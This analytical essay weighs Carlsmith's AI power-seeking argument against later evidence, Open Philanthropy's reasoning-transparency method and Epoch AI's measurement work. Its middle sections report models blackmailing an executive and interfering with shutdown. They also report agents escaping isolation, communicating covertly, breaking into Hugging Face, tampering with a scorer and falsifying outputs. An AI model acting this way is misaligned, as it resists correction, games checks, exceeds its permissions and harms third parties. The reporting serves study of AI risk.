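Carlsmith had to describe APS systems hypothetically in 2021. By 2026 companies were running AI agents that pursue a task for hours or days. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in July for a single set of cybersecurity experiments, and its researchers' spending on coding agents rose steeply during the year. The premise about incentives therefore looks much better supported. The three machine learning reviewers, who all put it at 50%, were too cautious, and most of the reviewers from outside the field were closer. The engineer had doubted the premise partly because demand for machine learning might slow, which has not happened.

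Carlsmith's feasibility premise also looks stronger, although it is arguable whether any system yet outperforms the best humans at a task such as hacking, as his definition requires. During the July experiments, agents found previously unknown flaws in another company's live systems and combined them within days. Skilled human teams can do this too, but none could easily put hundreds of people on it at once.

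Wallace thought developers would need to understand their agents' goals. OpenAI built these agents without that understanding and afterwards had to go through the agents' training records to learn why they had behaved as they did.

### Experiments on self-preservation

In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* judged that the evidence for extreme forms of misaligned power-seeking was concerning but inconclusive. Researchers have since tried to provoke such behaviour in AI models. They distinguish power-seeking, in which a model tries to acquire excessive or prohibited resources, from goal-guarding, in which it tries to stop people from changing its goals.

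In June 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to email at a fictional company. Each model had a harmless business goal, then read messages revealing that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few alternatives, so this rate doesn't predict how often a model would try blackmail in a real office. In a variant, Claude Opus 4 first had to judge whether the situation was real. It tried blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested. This weakens the hope that testing will reveal dangerous systems before companies deploy them.

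Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested resistance to shutdown more directly the same year. It gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Nanda, one of the twelve reviewers, then examined the same setup with a colleague at Google DeepMind and found that the interference stopped when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. They interpreted the earlier interference as the models putting the task first when given conflicting instructions, rather than as evidence of a wish to survive.

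The difference between these explanations matters less to Carlsmith's argument than it first appears, because instrumental convergence does not require a wish to survive either. The DeepMind result does count against his view that alignment is difficult, since one clearer sentence solved the problem in that case.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, and had relaxed some of the safeguards it applies to its products. The agents found an unapproved way to exchange messages, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

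OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what the agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

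In the test, the agents had to retrieve a hidden code from a piece of software by exploiting a specified weakness. For some of the software this was impossible, which the designers had not intended. The agents quickly found a shortcut that gave them the codes, but concluded that the scoring program would reject a code obtained that way. Hundreds of them then worked together to deceive or tamper with the scorer. METR concluded that the attack grew out of this work, and that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, more than stealing the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were worried about, so their effort was unnecessary.

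OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The accounts are compatible, since agents had several reasons for joining in. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, the most common was learning how to fool the scorer, and others were finding answers and obtaining credentials or shared computing resources.

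This fits Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking. The agents gained access that nobody had meant them to have, because it would help them achieve an ordinary goal, passing a test. OpenAI found that some went further, no longer reasoning about their own tasks but collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others ended their own runs, risking failure, to give the group information about the scorer.

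The agents were less devious than this might suggest. Over 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained outputs that an agent had deliberately falsified, but all of these were small trials that a reader could easily spot. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

These findings call for some caution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered only 7 to 13 July, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, although METR says the account notes any removal that matters to its conclusions. All three investigators work for organisations that study loss of control, so they were already inclined to take the possibility seriously.

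### What training had taught the agents

The philosophers' debate had lacked evidence about the goals that training produces, and the incident supplied some. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model responsible. Attempts to find hidden files, inspect system settings and probe the limits of the tools became more common during the run, and the training reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI believes the communication began with models that were trained to work in teams and then kept communicating on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

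The agents' persistence made things worse. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to use risky and forbidden methods. Training had apparently taught the model to keep going and to cheat when it could not succeed honestly. Together these habits led to the behaviour that Carlsmith had predicted from faulty objectives, although neither is a desire for power.

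This makes the premise about difficulty somewhat more plausible. OpenAI had already invested heavily in finding and fixing this kind of cheating, which had grown more elaborate as the models improved. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company concluded that the episode was as much a failure of alignment as of security. But Carlsmith's premise concerns systems that look attractive to deploy, and the main model in July was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI's main line, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI argues in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the guardrails on its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. METR did not check this because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its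 remit.

### Alarm and scepticism

The week after the reports came out, analysts said such coordination significantly raised the risk of AI escaping human control, according to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". A blogger who follows AI safety thought even this response was too complacent, because the company's plans treated the problem as mostly prosaic.

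The consultancy Forrester read less into the incident. OpenAI had given models a goal that rewarded breaking into software, reduced their tendency to refuse, and put them in an environment with a way out, so Forrester saw the lesson as one about containment and record-keeping, as with any dangerous test. The setting does explain a good deal, since similar agents with an ordinary office task would have had less reason to attack anybody. It doesn't explain everything, because the agents were supposed to attack test software and several recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then noted that the goal was still a solution. Another paused because the instructions did not cover real infrastructure, until a third gave the go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

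Thorstad published his latest critique in June, a month before the break-in. A philosophical sceptic could use his distinctions to read the incident as evidence that some agents will pursue power, at least when they are stuck, persistent and poorly contained, but not that they would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in their recorded reasoning suggests that they would have sought control of anything once they had it. A defender would reply that the grid controller in Carlsmith's argument didn't seek control either, beyond what its task required.

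### Damage, correction and disempowerment

No AI system has come close to causing a trillion dollars of damage, and even destroying Hugging Face entirely would not have done so. The incident is more informative about whether people correct failures while they are small, the question on which the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed most.

An OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected service, which happened to wipe the agents' message board. The tests resumed, and agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs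 that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI then responded forcefully, isolating the model, delaying its largest training runs and inviting outside investigators.

Reviewers who trusted in warnings, such as Aschenbrenner and the anonymous engineer, can cite that response. Soares, who had predicted that people would not respond adequately to warnings, can cite the delay of about seven weeks between the first observation and the alarm. The episode provides little evidence about a trillion-dollar failure, where the systems would be more capable and the company responsible might be less willing to stop using them.

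There is no evidence about permanent disempowerment. Many of the July agents stopped when their runs ended, and OpenAI could halt the tests once it knew what was happening. That is reassuring about the systems of 2026, but we can infer little from it about those of the 2050s. The last premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is mostly a moral claim that no experiment could settle.

As a rough test of the new evidence's effect, suppose a reader treats feasibility and strong incentives as certain and keeps all the other figures. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate then rises from 5% to about 10%, and the product of the superforecasters' medians rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. If the reader also treats the difficulty of alignment as certain, the figures become about 25% and 0.5%. The ratio between the two estimates grows from about 24 to about 50, even though the reader now treats half of Carlsmith's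 premises as certain.

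## Open reasoning in place of credentials

Readers could not rely on track records, because nobody can yet score a forecast of AI takeover, or on credentials, because most authors of these reports had no degree in the fields they wrote about. Open Philanthropy therefore had its staff write in a way that let readers judge the reasoning for themselves. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its researchers, described the method in a 2017 guide and called it reasoning transparency.

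### What the guide asks of a writer

Muehlhauser started from a question readers bring to any analysis, "How should I update my view in response to this?" To answer it, they need to know how much expertise the author has, what shortcuts the author took, how confident the author is in each claim, and what would change the author's mind. His main recommendations were that writers open with a summary whose points link to the longer arguments behind them, make clear which considerations matter most to the conclusions, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

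His advice on support is the most unusual part. He lists seventeen kinds of support, which can be combined. He distinguishes studies the writer has read carefully from those the writer has skimmed, and studies the writer feels qualified to assess from those the writer can barely follow. The list also includes expert opinion, arguments that seem questionable, vague impressions from conversations, and sources the writer remembers trusting but can no longer find.

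Most of his examples come from his own reports. In one on insomnia, he wrote that a cheap way of measuring sleep "supposedly (I haven't checked)" agrees well with the laboratory method. He guessed that developing a better measure would cost $2 million to $20 million, but added that the figure came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. In a report on which animals are conscious, he told readers that he had held his main philosophical assumptions before he began the research, so they should not take them as its conclusions.

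Scientific papers help readers with methods sections, open data and statements of conflicts of interest. But Muehlhauser complained that their authors often say little about how confident they are in different claims, and may cite a whole book without a page number. He thought they would rarely write a phrase like "I haven't checked". A journal's referee would probably ask the author to check such a claim or remove it, whereas Muehlhauser's method lets the author keep it and label it as unchecked. This suits broad questions, since no one person could carefully check everything from neuroscience to chip prices. But weak claims stay in the argument, and readers have to decide how much to discount them.

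### Where the authors' warnings pointed

If the method works, the reports should have turned out weakest where their authors said they were weak. The table compares four of these warnings with what happened later.

| Claim | Support | Author's warning | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years (Cotra) | One study read closely, another taken on an adviser's word | "Very little research" | Epoch AI's estimates put the improvement at about threefold a year |
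| Machines need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime (Cotra) | A judgement about how inefficiently machines learn | "Somewhat arbitrary" | After allowing for better algorithms since 2020, the largest run of 2025 was probably worth more than that, without producing transformative AI |
| Bottlenecks will probably not prevent 30% growth (Davidson) | A list of possible brakes | He had spent very little time on the issue | Benjamin Jones thought it was the most important issue |
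| Permanent disempowerment would almost certainly be a catastrophe (Carlsmith) | Moral judgement | He had not thought much about it | Tarsney questioned it, and the superforecasters' final median was 40% against his 95% |

These are the clearest cases, and the authors gave other warnings that have not yet been confirmed. Still, the pattern counts in the method's favour. A reader with no knowledge of algorithms or economics could have used the warnings to find the weak claims, as Nostalgebraist did when he quoted Cotra's own admission against her.

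But authors can only warn about weaknesses they suspect. Davidson did not flag a logical slip in his averaging of several lower bounds because he had not noticed it. Cotra gave a margin of error for her estimate of the gap between the brain and 2020 systems, but this did not address the objection that the kidney and solar-panel comparisons behind the estimate had no date attached.

That estimate also shows how slowly open criticism can work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post Yudkowsky published in December 2025, a defender of Cotra's report called the support for the comparison "very small and fragile" and pointed to an eight-page document. The defender wanted someone to repeat the comparison with machines from 2000 or 1950, which is nearly the point Schneider-Joseph made a few months later. Cotra had made the estimate public in 2020,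 so any reader could have asked for this test then.

### What a warning leaves undone

Cotra warned readers about her estimate of algorithmic progress but did not revise it. The warning helped readers decide how much to trust the number, but to decide whether another month of work on it would be worthwhile, she needed to know how much each input could change the forecast and how easily someone could reduce the uncertainty in that input.

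The brain's speed mattered more than algorithmic progress, since a tenfold error in it shifts the medium-horizon date much further than any rate or ceiling that Cotra considered for algorithms. But neuroscientists were unlikely to settle the brain's speed soon, while researchers have since estimated algorithmic progress from training runs and benchmark scores. Hardly anyone had made such measurements in 2020, so more reading would not have been enough to estimate that progress. Somebody with experience of training models might have seen that the measurements were feasible and worth funding.

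Publishing Cotra's model let other people try their own inputs. Cotra released it as a program, and Ought, a research organisation, linked it to a platform where readers could see one another's values for the inputs. Kokotajlo, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report, changed the inputs to values he thought more accurate and got a median forecast of about 2030. Although that was twenty years earlier than Cotra's, he called her report "the best thing that's ever been written about AI timelines" in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*. He compared it to a climate model, which scientists can improve part by part, and thought everyone's forecast should be a variation on it.

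Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson. He argued that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, its users should admit that they start from an intuition and then look for settings to match it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people generally fit models to what they already believe. Both points hold. The model fixes how the inputs determine the date, which is useful to people who disagree about the inputs, but it does little to stop anyone from choosing inputs to suit a date.

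Clear reasoning can therefore mislead a reader who assumes that the written argument produced the conclusion. Muehlhauser gave the example of his own report on consciousness, which contains a table that scores various animals on four factors, next to his probabilities that they are conscious. He explained that he had chosen the probabilities by intuition, then thought about which factors seemed to be influencing him, and filled in the table last. Readers who skip this explanation are likely to trust the table because they think he calculated the probabilities from the scores.

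Openness does not guarantee a better forecast either. On the EA Forum copy of the post, Toby Ord recalled asking staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 to draw their private forecasts for AGI. The eight median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of them was 2034. Many forecasters now expect a date closer to 2034 than to Cotra's 2050, and the exercise required no long report. However, Ord was recalling one exercise eight years later, and readers cannot tell which considerations the eight got right or whether they were lucky. Cotra's forecast was later, but other people could find out why and correct it.

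### Length, numbers and reviewers

Probably few of the people who repeat the median from Cotra's 169-page report have read all of it. A summary helps readers, but it also lets them quote the findings without the rest of the report. When Cotra released the draft, she asked people not to share it in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphics on social media, because the conclusions did not yet reflect the funder's institutional view and the report might contain errors.

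Even attentive readers overlooked the reports' qualifications. Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of Cotra's report in 2021, yet in a 2025 post he said it put the median date for AGI thirty years away. Matthew Barnett replied that Cotra had forecast something more demanding, AI that speeds up world economic growth tenfold. He still thought 2050 was a reasonable estimate for that, and his own median was about 2045. Yudkowsky also put Carlsmith's estimate at about 5%, although Carlsmith had raised it above 10% in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

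Muehlhauser had a good reason to encourage numbers, since readers interpret words like "plausible" differently. But people can easily copy a number into a budget or chart, and they usually leave out the warning beside it. Muehlhauser himself gave probabilities that chickens and cows are conscious, but said he had little reason to think his judgements were well calibrated. Hájek and Strasser made a related complaint about the decimal place in Davidson's draft. Still, without numbers, nobody could have seen which premises divided Carlsmith's reviewers.

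The authors also had no editor to make them finish. Cotra's report remained a draft, and neither she nor Carlsmith revised the original argument to match their later numbers. A journal would normally have required a consistent final version.

Another weakness was that the funder chose the people who advised its authors and reviewed their drafts. Karnofsky knew about the problem in 2016. In a passage that a commenter quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that the technical advisers he had spoken with most about AI were "close friends" (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt), and that they were relatively junior and not a representative sample of researchers. Amodei later advised Cotra, and Steinhardt commented on Carlsmith's report. Disclosures of this kind count in a writer's favor under Muehlhauser's method, but this one did not lead to different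 advisers.

Publishing hostile reviews, such as those by Jones and Thorstad, partly made up for how the experts were selected. That selection probably did more harm earlier, when the authors were deciding what to model, because reviewers mostly respond to the draft in front of them.

### Whose beliefs the reports were

In his 2025 post, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting badly reasoned beliefs, namely Cotra's median timeline and Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate, control its grants, and of promoting those beliefs at the expense of better ones. He said staff had told him that the two reports represented the funder's view and would affect whether his institute got money. To change his mind, he wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines and higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funds before ChatGPT appeared, not just that some employees had disagreed.

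Owen Cotton-Barratt had seen the reports as "earnest attempts" to work out what was true and to let other people engage with the reasoning. He thought the funder's size confused matters a little, but that having somebody do this at all was far more important. Yudkowsky replied that earnestness was not enough, because it is very hard to keep what pleases one's funders and friends from influencing one's beliefs about AI. He thought Open Philanthropy had not treated this as a serious problem.

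A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the funder supported, accepted that a median of about thirty years and a 10% risk fairly summarised the funder's views around 2020. But the researcher thought these views had made little difference to technical grants, because people prefer to fund work that would matter if AI came soon, when they can influence more. The researcher also recalled a staff member refusing to reveal a belief in case grantees adapted their own to it. Another commenter thought most AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than Yudkowsky's figures, and that most of the people making those grants had considered Carlsmith's estimate too low.

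In late 2021 Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. By the time of the discussion he thought it more likely than not by about 2031. He argued that a poor prediction need not lead to a poor decision, just as a trader can make a good decision about whether to buy a stock without forecasting its exact price. He said he had spent a lot of time asking what the funder should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

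Karnofsky made his claim about 2036 in 2016, four years before Cotra's report, so the reports did not create the funder's interest in AI. They did shape views inside the funder, since Karnofsky said Cotra's work left him with a median timeline of about 40 years. Yudkowsky's strongest charge, that long timelines controlled the grants, therefore looks wrong, but most of the evidence against it is recollections from people who had worked with the funder or taken its money.

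The evidence on promotion is mixed. Davidson's takeoff report, which pointed to a faster transition, appeared two months after ChatGPT, and a cynic might think the funder had waited until short timelines were respectable. An engineer who worked on it said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to the funder said they took short timelines seriously but did not want this known, because it might draw more developers into the field. If this is accurate, the published reports did not fully reflect what people close to the funder believed.

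Yudkowsky also said that all the prize money in the 2023 contest had gone to critics arguing for later dates or lower risk. A reply under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* explained that the funder had no single view on such questions and that other employees might have chosen different winners. Yudkowsky suspected that superforecasters had guessed which answers the funder wanted. But they forecast far less spending on training runs than Cotra did, and people trying to please her employer would presumably have forecast more. He accepted that they might simply have been bad at forecasting AI.

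Outside the organisation, the reports probably had more influence than their authors intended. Astral Codex Ten put the funder's wealth at $20 billion in 2022 and thought this was probably most of the money in AI safety. The former grantee agreed that some communities had deferred heavily to the organisation's views, but attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money. Reputation and money are hard to separate when the organisation pays many of the people who judge its reasoning.

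### The decision to publish less

When GiveWell and Good Ventures launched Open Philanthropy under its own name, it explained that "open" meant both considering many causes and being open about its work. It had begun to become less open about its work before Muehlhauser wrote his guide. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that staff would stop writing in detail about every grant and would use the word "transparency" less, because it suggested that they would explain everything.

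AI was one of his main examples. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about its risks, but they only outlined views that rested on many private conversations. He also worried that opponents would misread the funder as alarmist. Because a general audience could not see the full case, it rarely offered useful criticism, so he relied on people who already knew the subject.

The long reports that began in 2020 were an expensive exception to this policy, on the topic he had found hardest to explain. They attracted useful criticism from strangers, but mostly from members of forums that had argued about AI for years rather than from a general audience.

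Coefficient Giving's head of communications wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that the organisation's early "radical transparency didn't scale well". Staff once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote candidly about the possible drawbacks of new hires. Openness is now one of the organisation's four operating values, alongside ownership, calibration and inclusiveness.

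## Epoch AI and the move from single reports to standing measurement

A long report starts to go out of date when its author stops working on it. Cotra's figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms reflected conditions in 2020, and checking them meant recording, model by model, what AI developers did next. Epoch AI, which had also programmed Davidson's takeoff simulation, did most of that work. Its measurements showed that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

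### From a spreadsheet to an institute

According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, Jaime Sevilla and other volunteers began collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021 because they thought the industry had too much hype and too little evidence. They filled a shared spreadsheet with each model's training compute, parameter count and amount of training data. Early in 2022 they published an analysis of more than 100 models, and in June seven people launched Epoch.

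Sevilla, the director, had studied mathematics and computer science. *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) profiled him two years after Epoch AI's launch, when he was 28. Epoch AI introduced the others at the launch. Tamay Besiroglu had been a researcher at MIT and had led strategy at the forecasting site Metaculus. Lennart Heim worked on computing policy at the think tank RAND. Pablo Villalobos had been a software engineer, Anson Ho had a bachelor's degree in physics, and Edu Roldán wrote software. Marius Hobbhahn, one of Cotra's critics, was probably the closest to a specialist. As a group they knew more about computing than Open Philanthropy's authors, but most were also generalists.

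Epoch AI had close ties from the start to the reports it would later correct. Davidson advised the new organisation, and two of its first publications were Ho's guides to Cotra's report and Davidson's. The guide to Cotra's report already included Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI's well-known estimate of training compute growth was too high. Epoch AI also found that the trend may have been breaking down when OpenAI published it. Epoch AI's database now covers more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950, and anyone can download and reuse it.

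### Who pays

In the *Epoch Impact Report 2022*, Epoch AI asked donors for $6.07 million over two years, and in April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $6.9 million. Epoch AI lists every donation of at least $70,000, and these add up to about $50 million. About $48 million of that came from Open Philanthropy under its old and new names, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Among the smaller donors, Carl Shulman, whose ideas Davidson used in his takeoff report, gave $100,000, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave $200,000 towards a benchmark.

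Epoch also does contract work for governments, investors and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It invests part of its savings in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that they will gain value in scenarios where its work matters most.

Epoch AI therefore depends almost entirely on the funder whose forecasts it checks. Its data have contradicted those forecasts, which is some evidence of independence. But the corrections mostly pointed to faster progress, which a funder that has prepared for advanced AI since 2015 had little reason to dislike. Publishing the data is a better safeguard than promising neutrality, because readers who distrust the arrangement can recompute the trends themselves.

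### Estimating a training run

When a developer publishes enough detail, estimating the training compute of a language model takes one line. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two FLOP per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

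6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Few leading companies now publish those two numbers, so Epoch's researchers often start from the hardware instead:

chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved

Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for the same model, on chips that peak at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed, they would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two methods agree if the chips achieved about 35% of their peak, a normal figure. An analyst who didn't know the answer might have assumed anything from 30% to 50%, and would have estimated between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

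For a secretive company, the analyst also has to infer the number of chips and the length of the run from press reports and executives' remarks. If each of those could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about three. When the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a threefold error shifts the trend by only about eight months. That is tiny compared with the spread of Cotra's anchors, so errors in measuring existing models add very little to the uncertainty about dates.

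### Estimating algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, because it means comparing the compute a model used with what an older design would have needed for the same result. Suppose an older design needed 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score, and two years later a newer one needs 10²³. The compute required has fallen 16-fold, which is equivalent to halving every six months.

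In 2024, an Epoch team that included Ho and Besiroglu fitted one curve to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Because gains compound, the two ends of that interval imply very different totals after several years.

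| Time for the requirement to halve | Gain in one year | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 20 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 180 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 4,100 times |

Epoch's later method, which relies on the Llama families, gives an even wider range, partly because it divides one uncertain number by another and then takes an exponential. If extra compute produced a quarter less capability than the Llama models suggest, with all else equal, the central estimate would rise from sixfold a year to almost elevenfold. Measurement has therefore raised the central estimate and shown that Cotra's range was much too narrow.

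### How GATE works

Cotra and Davidson largely assumed how fast spending on AI would grow. Epoch AI's *GATE*, released in March 2025, calculates it with an iterative simulation. The name stands for "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous" model, where "endogenous" means that the model works out investment from its other assumptions.

1. The economy divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing equipment, and research into better chips and algorithms.
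2. Spending on equipment and research increases effective compute. Better chips help only the equipment bought from then on, while better software improves every chip already installed.
3. Part of the compute goes into training, and more training lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This step follows Cotra's framework, among others.
4. The rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can do. Displaced people either all move to the remaining tasks or all stop working, depending on the setting.
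5. People, digital workers, capital and fixed resources such as land produce output, and the cycle starts again.

An imaginary social planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time. Expanding quickly costs extra, chip efficiency has physical limits, and the tasks AI cannot yet perform hold back total output.

The planner invests enormous sums before AI earns much because reaching full automation sooner is so valuable. If full automation would raise world output from $100 trillion to $300 trillion a year, bringing it forward by a year is worth about $200 trillion, and the planner would give up $20 trillion to do so. Real investors capture only part of the gain and cannot be sure it will come. The model has optional settings for both problems, which reduce investment.

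In the simulations, investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. Even with modest returns to research, the economy gathers enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During the transition, the economy grows by 6% to 60% a year, or two to 20 times the usual 3%.

GATE assumes that every task becomes automatable once there is enough compute and innovation. Its conclusion about automation follows partly from this assumption, which the model doesn't test. The technical paper on *GATE* also acknowledges that the model has no input for data, treats an algorithmic improvement as equally valuable at every scale, and leaves out new kinds of work that might appear. One of Davidson's reviewers had found the same problem with algorithmic improvements in his model two years earlier.

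With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch called this unrealistic in the announcement and advised readers to use the results to understand how the process works, not to rely on the numbers. Calculating spending instead of assuming a trend made the model more complete, but its first-year estimate was much less accurate than a simple extrapolation would have been.

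### Reviewers on both sides

Epoch published two long reviews of the model, as Open Philanthropy had done for its reports. The economist Ben Golub called the model "an impressive achievement" and thought a good economics journal might publish it. He especially liked its separate treatment of hardware and software. His one real disagreement was with the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers. He pointed out that companies can switch copies of a program on and off as needed, so chips and algorithms accumulate instead.

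Golub's list of missing pieces was longer. GATE uses one fixed number for how well AI and people substitute for each other. But an AI that starts as an assistant to experienced staff might later replace or manage them, and he suspected that many of the predictions would not hold under such changes. He also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies. Because AI companies ignore some of the harm their products might do, he thought slowing development might benefit society, a possibility that a model built around underinvestment in research doesn't cover. He could not have explained the main insight to a colleague in a short conversation.

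Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent about three hours on his review. In comments that Epoch AI posted, he wrote that GATE does better than earlier models at showing how income from AI pays for more chip factories. But he thought it made "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions, such as what happens when AI researchers become much faster or better than people. As far as he could tell, the model in effect ignored superhuman performance. It also did not separate compute for research experiments from compute for training and running products, although he thought experiments used more. On the website, the scenario labelled as the 95th percentile was much slower than his own median expectation.

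Economists had the opposite reaction to the speed. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts of an economics podcast were amazed that the default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Both complaints can be right, because GATE's planner invests far faster than real companies could, while its AI systems improve research less than Greenblatt expects. Epoch had chosen reviewers with very different views, but the model has over forty parameters, and neither reviewer could say precisely which ones explained his disagreement.

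### OpenAI's secret benchmark

Epoch also tests AI models, and this work damaged its reputation most. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

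In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor who had worked on the dataset complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The Decoder reported that more than 60 had contributed, and that most had expected only Epoch to use their work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still preparing as an independent test.

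Besiroglu apologised, saying that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming the funder until around the launch of o3 and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. According to the clarification, however, the contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch told only some of them, so part of the failure was its own choice.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because outsiders could not check it. Others worried more about testing, because a company that can run hundreds of small experimental models on a hard benchmark can see which ideas work. Some contributors had probably thought they were helping to warn the public about dangerous systems. A commenter who defended the project thought the public benefit of knowing what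 AI can do outweighed these concerns.

Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI had secretly paid for the benchmark, received privileged access to it and then graded itself. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors, before they take part, who is sponsoring the work and who has access to the data. Academic journals routinely require such disclosures from authors, but Epoch had grown into a sizeable institute without adopting the same rule for its benchmark.

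### Errors in 42% of the problems

In other respects Epoch works much like an established research institute. It has permanent researchers, engineers and web developers who maintain the databases. It publishes error ranges and has presented papers at machine-learning conferences, where neither Epoch nor its funder chooses the referees. It also publishes corrections, the largest of which so far concerns FrontierMath.

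In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the dataset, and on 12 June Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of it. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the counts.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (the hardest) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the revision | 300 | 50 | 350 |
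| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer awards a point if the result matches the answer on file. If the answer on file is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no point. If a third of the problems had been faulty in this way, a perfect solver would have scored about 67%, and readers could not have detected the errors from the published scores.

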